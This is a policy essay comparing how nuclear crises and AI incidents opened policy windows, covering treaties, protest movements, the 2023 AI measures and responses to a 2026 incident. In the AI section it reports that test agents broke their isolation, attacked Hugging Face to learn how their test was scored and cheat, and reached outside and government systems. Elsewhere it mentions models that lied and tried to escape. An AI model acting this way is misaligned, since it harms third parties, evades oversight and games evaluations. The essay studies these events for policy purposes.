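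A 1976 protocol set out messages for the American and Soviet governments to use in such an emergency. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) says the protocol may have been entirely secret until 2013. These arrangements did not work especially well in November 1979, when Brezhnev complained to Carter only after reading about the false alarm in the press. In 1982 Congress asked the Pentagon to study better ways of preventing accidental war, which led to a faster hotline in 1984 and, in 1987, to centres in both capitals for exchanging warnings. The false alarms may have encouraged these steps, though fear of nuclear terrorism did too.

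Quiet fixes could also be very slow. In the early 1970s Sandia engineers designed a safer electrical system for bombs that blocked stray current from reaching the detonators. Some of its parts were meant to fail early in a fire so the bomb could not go off. From 1974 the engineers urged the armed services to fit the system to older weapons or retire them, but the services disliked the cost and had other priorities. Strategic Air Command kept one of the missile types that most worried the engineers on its alert bombers until June 1990. The Defense Secretary removed it that month, after the laboratories' directors had warned Congress and newspapers had covered the story.

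## Did prepared advocates or ready proposals decide what followed?

When governments acted after a nuclear shock, they usually adopted a proposal that officials or legislators had already written. Campaigners were often better organised than those officials, but no government in the main cases adopted a text that a mass movement had written. The table lists Hiroshima twice because it led to two separate decisions.

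| Event | Proposal ready beforehand | Organised advocates | Leaders' prior beliefs | Outcome | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, control at home | Officials' draft of the May-Johnson bill | Scientists, who organised afterwards | Truman at first backed May-Johnson | Civilian commission, 1946 | Partial |
| Hiroshima, international control | General principle only | The same scientists, busy with the bill | Stalin wanted a bomb; Truman was wary of giving his up | No agreement | None |
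| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | A goal and a rough cost, but no workable design | Strauss, Teller, McMahon | Truman was unwilling to give up the American lead | Hydrogen bomb programme | Close on the goal |
| Korean War, 1950 | NSC-68 | Nitze and State Department planners | Truman wanted to limit spending | Huge military build-up | Close |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Murray's secret moratorium idea | Few until 1957 | Eisenhower preferred other kinds of arms control | Testing halt, 1958–61 | Partial |
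| Sputnik, 1957 | Plans for student aid | Hill, Elliott and their allies | Eisenhower was calm and disliked heavy spending | Education act, NASA, ARPA | Close for student loans |
| Cuba, 1962 | Draft partial test ban | Arms control officials, SANE | Kennedy favoured a ban; Khrushchev had refused this one | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nearly word for word |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Campaigners' moratorium; officials' emergency zones | Anti-nuclear movement; utilities | Carter thought the country needed reactors | New safety rules and INPO | Close for the zones, none for the moratorium |
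| False alarms, 1979–80 | Odom's secret case against launch on warning | Arms controllers, busy with SALT II | Officials trusted the safeguards | Better equipment and procedures | None on launch policy |
| Autumn 1983 | Reagan's zero option; the freeze | Freeze movement | Reagan disliked nuclear weapons | INF Treaty, 1987 | Close for the zero option, none for the freeze |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines | IAEA staff and several governments | Gorbachev already wanted better relations | Two treaties | Very close |

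### Comparing the cases in pairs

In 1946 the same scientists campaigned over the same weapon and won civilian control of atomic energy in the United States, but no international agreement. Preparation explains little of the difference. In Congress, the bill that was ready first lost to a later one, and the international talks failed even though the Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave American diplomats a detailed plan. Congress had to pass some law to replace the Army's wartime arrangements, whereas an international agreement needed Stalin's consent, and both governments could continue their bomb programmes if the UN talks failed.

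The burden each measure imposed may explain the different outcomes after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl better than whether advocates or proposals were ready. After Three Mile Island, a national movement failed to get a moratorium that would have deprived the country of a lot of electricity. After Chernobyl, governments quickly turned guidelines into treaties that imposed almost no burden, although nobody had marched for them. In both cases, officials turned existing plans into rules when they were easy to carry out and avoided more demanding ones.

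The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, points out in a 2025 comparison of past crises that Three Mile Island also prepared governments for Chernobyl. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the IAEA to offer voluntary safety reviews of working plants from 1982, and WANO later copied INPO.

The Cuban Missile Crisis and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were near misses that the public heard about quickly. The leaders' experience and their relations with each other seem to have mattered more to what followed than whether a proposal was ready. The Cuban crisis led to a test ban treaty that had already been drafted, while the false alarms, for which nobody had publicly proposed a suitable remedy, changed little. But a finished treaty was available in 1979 too, because Carter and Brezhnev had signed SALT II that June. Neither treaty would have prevented the kind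 of near miss it is paired with here. Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been frightened, and by the summer of 1963 both had reasons to want an agreement. Carter's advisers told him that the warning system had coped, and relations with Moscow were getting worse.

In the hydrogen bomb decision, the side that wanted more weapons was better prepared. Strauss and his allies could speed up an existing programme, while Fermi and Rabi had only outlined a pledge not to build the bomb. Nehru's standstill proposal of 1954 was just as sketchy, yet the nuclear powers eventually stopped testing for almost three years. Nehru had spoken in public, and fallout had alarmed people in allied countries, whereas Fermi and Rabi's idea stayed in a secret report.

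### Was a ready proposal necessary or sufficient?

A ready proposal was not necessary. No finished plan existed for the McMahon bill, INPO or ARPA when the events that prompted them occurred. In each case, either the policy window stayed open for months or a small group could act without much outside consent.

Having a proposal ready was not enough to secure an agreement. The draft partial test ban had been available for eleven months when negotiators initialled the final text, and six years passed before the zero option was agreed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), which covers failures of Soviet-American cooperation as well as successes, includes Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of July 1955, under which each country would have let the other photograph its territory from the air. The proposal was specific and had the president's full support, but the Soviet government rejected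 it two weeks later. Governments signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Ready proposals mostly affected what governments adopted and how fast. The 1962 draft and the IAEA guidelines supplied much of the wording of the treaties that followed and let negotiators finish quickly. The speed is weaker evidence of the proposals' influence than the wording is, because those treaties were also easier for governments to accept than measures such as the later safety convention.

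Prepared advocates also mattered, but many of the effective ones worked inside governments or international agencies. Goodby, Nitze and the IAEA's staff wrote texts and were still in their jobs when they became useful. Scholars disagree about how much people outside government achieved.

### Mass movements, coalitions and experts

In *The Power of Protest*, Wittner (2004) makes the largest claim for outsiders, that a worldwide mass movement forced governments into nuclear restraint. His best evidence comes from officials' own statements. Dulles said the United States could not resist pressure for arms limits without losing its allies' good will and "the support of a large part of our own people". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave most of the credit for the 1963 treaty to two American groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace.

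Officials also said that public opinion kept them from using the bomb. *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009) quotes the American ambassador to the UN complaining in 1956 that the bomb had acquired "a bad name". Bundy and Nixon both recalled that the public reaction to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have been too damaging. Public opinion was not the only restraint, since a president also had to consider how the Soviet Union and China would respond. But the stigma could build up over decades without any policy window.

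Wittner's case is weaker on treaties. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he sees a correlation between the movement's peaks and arms control. But protest tended to peak when governments were testing or deploying new weapons, which gave the governments their own reasons to negotiate. The 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences fit the pattern less well, since the late-1960s protests against missile defence were much smaller than those of 1982.

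A better example is the 1992 law that halted American nuclear tests for nine months and required an end to testing by late 1996. Disarmament groups had worked for it for years with sympathetic members of Congress, and no accident or crisis prompted it. The end of the Cold War helped the groups by removing much of the reason for testing.

Knopf makes the more modest claim that protesters can form coalitions with members of Congress or quietly help officials who want arms control argue for it with colleagues. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) tested the general idea statistically and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on long-range nuclear weapons.

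One of Wittner's quotations supports Knopf. In October 1983 Reagan told Shultz that if arms control "remains an issue", he might go to Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan already wanted abolition, and the pressure seems to have given him a reason to raise it, though Wittner presents this as a president giving way to protest. The main objection to Knopf's finding is that a government can seek talks without reaching an agreement, and may offer them mainly to quieten protesters. Giugni, who studies social movements, also questions the common assumption that they substantially affect policy.

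In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista studies networks of scientists, doctors and peace campaigners who carried ideas to Moscow. He recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences did not at first accept that missile defences could be dangerous. American colleagues worked hard to persuade them that each side had to be able to retaliate. The American and Soviet governments limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

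Evangelista's most detailed evidence in *Explaining the Cold War's end* comes from documents and interviews about Gorbachev's decision, announced at the UN in December 1988, to cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million and withdraw equipment suited to a rapid invasion. In April 1988 the Foreign Ministry had asked a civilian research institute for a proposal, and the Defence Ministry declined an invitation to take part. The idea of forces that could defend but not invade came largely from Danish and West German researchers and an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme.

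Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, object that economic decline pushed the Soviet Union to retreat and created the demand for new ideas. The stronger that pressure was, the less it mattered who advised Gorbachev, because any adviser would have recommended something similar. Evangelista answers that Soviet leaders had worried about the economy for decades without doing what Gorbachev did. He also finds almost no evidence that the generals wanted cuts to gain a breathing space.

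Economic decline probably explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army. It explains less well why he removed offensive equipment in particular, or why he asked for nothing in return. The experts' ideas probably influenced those choices.

The disarmament experts' success depended on access to one powerful man. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that they lost influence after 1989, when they faced fewer restrictions but the Soviet system had become less centralised. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that disarmament activism affects democracies much more than dictatorships. That is very likely true of marches but seems less true of experts a dictator is willing to listen to.

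Other scholars credit state interests. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, cites Hedley Bull's judgment that the main agreements of 1963 to 1972 served the superpowers' shared interest in "the existing distribution of power". The partial test ban fits this view, because it let both keep testing underground while hindering new nuclear powers. But governments do not always know what their interests require. Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), argues that American experts created much of the shared understanding on which arms control rested. Interests seem to have limited what leaders would sign, but within those limits outsiders could influence an agreement's subject, its terms and sometimes its date.

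### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space looked at nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and epidemics to see when a warning leads to an international agreement. It proposes five conditions that should be in place beforehand:

- an established institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
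- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- solutions that governments can adopt quickly

The Option Space's best case after Chernobyl is the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a seasonal "hole" in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. The Option Space credits the agreement to preparation by the UN Environment Programme, new chemicals from the manufacturer DuPont, and support from Shultz inside the Reagan administration. Governments have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

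The ozone case fits the conditions imperfectly, because governments acted before the cause was fully established and before replacements for CFCs were on sale. Scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs about two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and said in 1986 that it would need about five years to bring them to market.

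International responses to the epidemics were mixed. The Option Space says that SARS in 2003 led to stronger International Health Regulations but no new treaty, and that Ebola in 2014 produced no new binding agreement. This probably understates the response to SARS, since the revised regulations are legally binding. The revision is also another example of a ready proposal, because governments had asked for it in 1995 and the work was unfinished when the outbreak began. In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted one in 2025, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States is not taking part. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm reached every country, but rivalry between the United States and China and the dispute over the virus's origin made cooperation harder.

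The conditions can also be applied to nuclear cases that the Option Space did not study in detail. Castle Bravo caused harm across borders, its cause was soon clear, and halting tests was a simple remedy. The nuclear powers still took more than four years to stop testing, because for most of that time they wanted to continue. After Fukushima, the IAEA was in place and Switzerland eventually proposed a text, but governments with large nuclear industries did not want binding rules. Both cases support the condition about political incentives.

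The Cuban missile crisis is harder to fit to the list. It caused no harm across borders, and the three governments settled the treaty themselves in Moscow, with no technical agency in charge. Fear of future harm can apparently be enough, and a small group of governments may not need an institution to bring them together.

Political incentives therefore explain most of what followed, and they are difficult to judge without knowing the result. Egeland (2022), in *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, finds this problem in the common claim that relaxed tensions cause arms control. The argument is circular because people usually recognise that tensions have relaxed by seeing that governments have agreed on arms control. The Option Space itself calls its conditions a rough map and says they overlap.

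### Limits of the evidence

Eleven decisions are too few to separate five or six possible causes, and one case often influenced another. For example, many of the people who lobbied the Senate in 1963 came from the fallout campaigns of the 1950s.

Famous events are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember shocks that were followed by change. Including near misses only partly corrects this bias, since nobody knows how many remain secret. Studying only shocks leaves out cases in which policy changed without one. Egeland cites Sweden, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme after a long and divisive public debate, while the nearby Soviet Union was building up its arsenal.

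Bonin's *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (2016) avoids some of this bias by comparing pairs of nuclear rivals since 1949, including pairs that agreed on very little, such as the United States and China. Bonin explains arms control by the military balance, the level of hostility and how similarly the rivals think about nuclear weapons. He does not include shocks or advocates among his conditions, so his results cannot show how much either contributed.

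In hindsight, proposals look readier and events more influential than they were. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the Vienna Convention, a treaty on the ozone layer, among the results of the discovery of the ozone hole. But governments adopted the convention in March 1985, before scientists published the discovery that May.

Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, but that doesn't prove it. Evangelista points out that Soviet economic trouble passes too easily, because it was present for decades. The existence of an earlier proposal is weak evidence for the same reason, so a close match in wording or mechanism between the proposal and what followed counts for more.

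Leaders faced several pressures at once. Dulles had both diplomatic and technical reasons to recommend a testing halt in April 1958. A record of the meeting survives, so historians can at least see which arguments he used. The evidence on Khrushchev's reasons in 1963 is much thinner and comes partly from his memoirs and from what he chose to tell American visitors.

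## Have AI incidents opened policy windows?

The four questions for judging a nuclear shock also work for AI. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 led to an American executive order, new government institutes and additions to a European law. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), the agents broke into another company's computers. By early December 2026 the break-in had led to hearings, lawsuits, company promises and some action in California, but no federal statute.

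### ChatGPT and the measures of 2023

ChatGPT's release was neither an accident nor an attack, and it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely. Like Sputnik, it mattered because people saw future danger in a new ability. Ministers could also try the chatbot themselves, which resembles what Kingdon called personal experience.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory stopped. Three weeks after the letter, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published its recommendations to governments, which included outside audits and national AI agencies.

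On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. The statement probably helped prompt the summit, but Sunak had met the same three executives the week before it appeared.

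| Measure | Date | What existed before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary American guidance | January 2023 | Two public drafts, which Congress had requested in a law of January 2021 |
| President Biden's executive order, which made developers report their largest training runs | October 2023 | No draft, but a 1950 law gave him the power |
| Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union | November 2023 | No plan for a summit |
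| British and American AI safety institutes | November 2023 | General proposals only |
| Rules on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023, in force August 2024 | A 2021 bill and a nearly finished text on general-purpose AI |

The European law is the best example here of a ready proposal. The European Commission's 2021 bill regulated particular uses of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants, and barely covered systems with many uses. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 to fill that gap. Member states agreed on a version that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for ChatGPT to have influenced it. The European Parliament added stricter duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect their own AI companies, tried and failed to replace these duties with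 codes of conduct. The final act requires developers of the largest models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Europe would have had an AI law anyway, but ChatGPT made its rules on general models much stronger.

The safety institutes owed less to a finished plan. In a 2021 paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems, but had not designed an institute. Britain could create one quickly because doing so required only money and a decision by ministers. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was even easier to accept because its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" committed them to very little.

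The window had closed by early 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and three weeks later the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris. The American institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

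OpenAI had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. The public learned of the attack in stages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company had disclosed it by 23 July, less than two weeks after it began, and first described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible.

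The attack meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that worse could happen. Legislators and the public seem to have learned of it at about the same time, though OpenAI knew first. It is less clear that the attack was rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, so the attack was unusual mainly in its scale.

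The attack hurt nobody and left nothing to photograph, so it resembles the NORAD false alarms more than Chernobyl. But interest in the false alarms soon faded, while attention to the attack grew for two months. New disclosures were probably the main reason. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry eight weeks after the attack and cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

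More incidents came to light in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's fourth disclosure of a model reaching outside systems during a test, and OpenAI's admission that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites. That month a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". These events fit O'Donovan's suggestion that experience of a problem has to accumulate before a window opens, and they make it hard to separate the effect of the July attack from the effects of what followed.

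### Letters, hearings and lawsuits

Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He called the company's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about human extinction to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Other senators sent their own questions, and ABC News took the separate letters as a sign of growing concern in Washington (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general also signed a letter about the attack.

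Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI on 30 September, and Altman declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so a company would have to pay even if nobody could prove it was careless. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey worried that many incidents never become public.

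The plaintiffs in the lawsuits are asking courts to impose restrictions that Congress has not. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group seeks an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Florida has asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued several companies to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. California filed its own suit on 16 November. Its central claim, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

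None of this has changed policy yet. The hearing produced no rule, and the suits may take years. A court order could still change policy, and discovery in the California case may reveal facts that OpenAI would rather keep private.

### What the companies did

AI companies moved faster than governments, as the utilities had after Three Mile Island. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run rival laboratories, endorsed the essay without promising anything similar. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model because of safety concerns. It released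 a successor in mid-November.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. These assessors can publish their findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The embedded assessors fit the prepared-advocates hypothesis fairly well. METR already had staff, methods and working relationships with the companies. Soon after the attack became public, METR called on the companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. But METR depends on the companies' consent. INPO, the utilities' institute, had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and no American agency has a comparable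 role in AI.

Competition law may also limit what companies can do together. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action alleging that the slowdown is an illegal agreement among competitors.

### What governments adopted

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors | Early September 2026 | State law | Both bills dated from early 2025 |
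| Governor Newsom's order on AI safety rules | 18 September | Binds state agencies, which must draft the rules | SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024 |
| Accord between President Trump and six companies | 29 September | Voluntary | Similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023 |
| Executive order on the term "Super Intelligence" | 29 September | Binds federal agencies | None |
| Deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors | Early December | Unclear | The September accord |

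California offers the strongest evidence that the Hugging Face attack changed policy. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that industry lobbying had weakened, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). SB 53 did not cover the attack, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains. Nine days after Pho's article, Newsom told state agencies to draft new rules and revived the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links the order to alarm over rogue AI.

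Newsom took up an idea he had rejected two years earlier, and Wiener had already written the text. A possible presidential run may have given Newsom another motive. On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The federal measures are much weaker. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Five days later he promised an "AI Force" and said his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. The accord of 29 September commits companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". That day's executive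 order has even less to do with safety. It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

Trump's tone softened in the autumn. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The task force he had promised, now called the Super Intelligence Force, has since set the deadline for hiring auditors. This makes the accord more specific, though it is unclear what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

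No international agreement seems to have followed. Such an agreement would need, among other things, tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In July, a statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

### Bills in Congress

Congress already had relevant bills before it when the news broke. On 25 June, a House member had introduced a bill requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The FRONTIER Act, which proposed audits and transparency reports, appeared by 23 July, but its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

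Other proposals responded directly to the attack. One would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down advanced models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). Another, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried the quicker route of adding language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

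Progress then stopped, and by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models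 do to others, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. SAFE is the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

Some ideas in these bills predate the attack. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private organisations to check models under government supervision, an idea that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out in 2019. CAISI exists because of the policy window that ChatGPT opened. The limits on the pace of development are newer and resemble what the companies' employees asked for in July.

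Congress may still act. Democrats are due to take control in January, and changes in party control open policy windows more predictably than accidents do.

### Containing the issue, and the argument about China

OpenAI's behaviour was partly issue containment. It set the period that METR could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could also redact anything not already public. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. But a company intent on containment would have kept the investigators out, whereas OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited METR's staff back twice to see more. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing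 important to them.

The White House contained the issue more effectively. Like Shultz after *The Day After*, Trump offered a remedy that left existing policy mostly in place. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

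Sputnik led to a race because it was a rival's success, whereas the Hugging Face attack was an American company's failure. China still came up as a reason not to slow down. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said at the September hearing. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared her worry. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His point is reasonable, though it concerns control of agents inside China more than the speed of Chinese research. The race argument also applies much less to outside audits or liability for damage than to a pause, and Ernst herself wanted stronger safeguards.

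### Polls before and after

| Date | Question put to Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Pew: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 37% more concerned |
| December 2022 | The same | 38% more concerned |
| August 2023 | The same | 52% more concerned |
| April 2023 | YouGov: concern that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
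| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute: whether to slow down or speed up AI development (voters only) | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac: concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Published October 2026 | AP-NORC: the speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Only the Pew figures come from asking the same question repeatedly. They barely changed between November 2021 and December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, then rose by 14 points in the next eight months. ChatGPT's rapid spread, the release of GPT-4 and the public warnings all happened in those eight months, so the poll cannot show which of them mattered most.

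The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The Quinnipiac figure is far above YouGov's from 2023, but agreeing that AI "could threaten" survival is easier than agreeing that it will end the human race. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had already found a large majority for slowing AI down three years before the attack. Public opinion may therefore have changed less than the attention politicians paid to it. Similarly, most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze before *The Day After*.

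## How could AI safety advocates prepare for the next incident?

AI safety advocates disagree about how much effort to put into preparing for incidents. Some want to draft laws and treaties in advance, agree on who will speak to the press, and line up investigators who can quickly work out what an AI system did. Others think that waiting for an incident has replaced the slower work of persuading people, and that an incident will change little without it.

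### Does a warning shot explain itself?

The main argument for preparing is that attention may last only weeks, and the first plausible explanation of an event tends to stick. If a company blames a fault in one product and a month passes before anyone offers a better explanation, legislators may deal with that product and move on. Advocates who had prepared could brief officials and reporters within two or three days and ask for something specific.

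Critics, including some who campaign for a pause in AI development, reply that people need to understand the danger before an event can alarm them. Someone who has never thought about AI escaping human control will see a clumsy escape as a bug. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a 2025 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than any human), points out that models have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". It also expects any survivable disaster to come from a fairly weak system. The public might then blame terrorists or a faulty safety filter, and AI companies might argue that the solution is smarter models. The supplement therefore advises against "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe".

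People who favour preparation can accept most of this. Their best reply is that persuasion alone leaves legislators worried but with no proposal to vote on, and that many people will not listen until there has been an incident. The two sides mainly disagree about how to divide time and money. Advocates who expect policy to change in sudden jumps will keep draft texts up to date and staff free for emergencies, while those who expect slow, laborious progress will recruit volunteers and visit legislators.

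The nuclear cases give each side some support. The Chernobyl treaties needed no public campaign, but they required little of governments. The anti-nuclear movement spent years persuading people before Three Mile Island and still did not get its moratorium. The fallout movement did most of its persuading after Castle Bravo, while the tests continued. Persuading people beforehand probably matters most when advocates want a demanding measure after a single event with little visible damage, and many AI incidents are likely to be of that kind.

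*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, notes that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and examines why it got so much attention. One reason is that it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Senator Hawley also cited earlier warnings about extinction when he opened his inquiry, which suggests that years of argument had given him a way to interpret the news.

### Draft treaties and laws

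The most ambitious text on offer is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model:

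- Above 10²⁴ calculations, the treaty would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², there would be no restriction.

Under the proposed treaty, governments would track down existing AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

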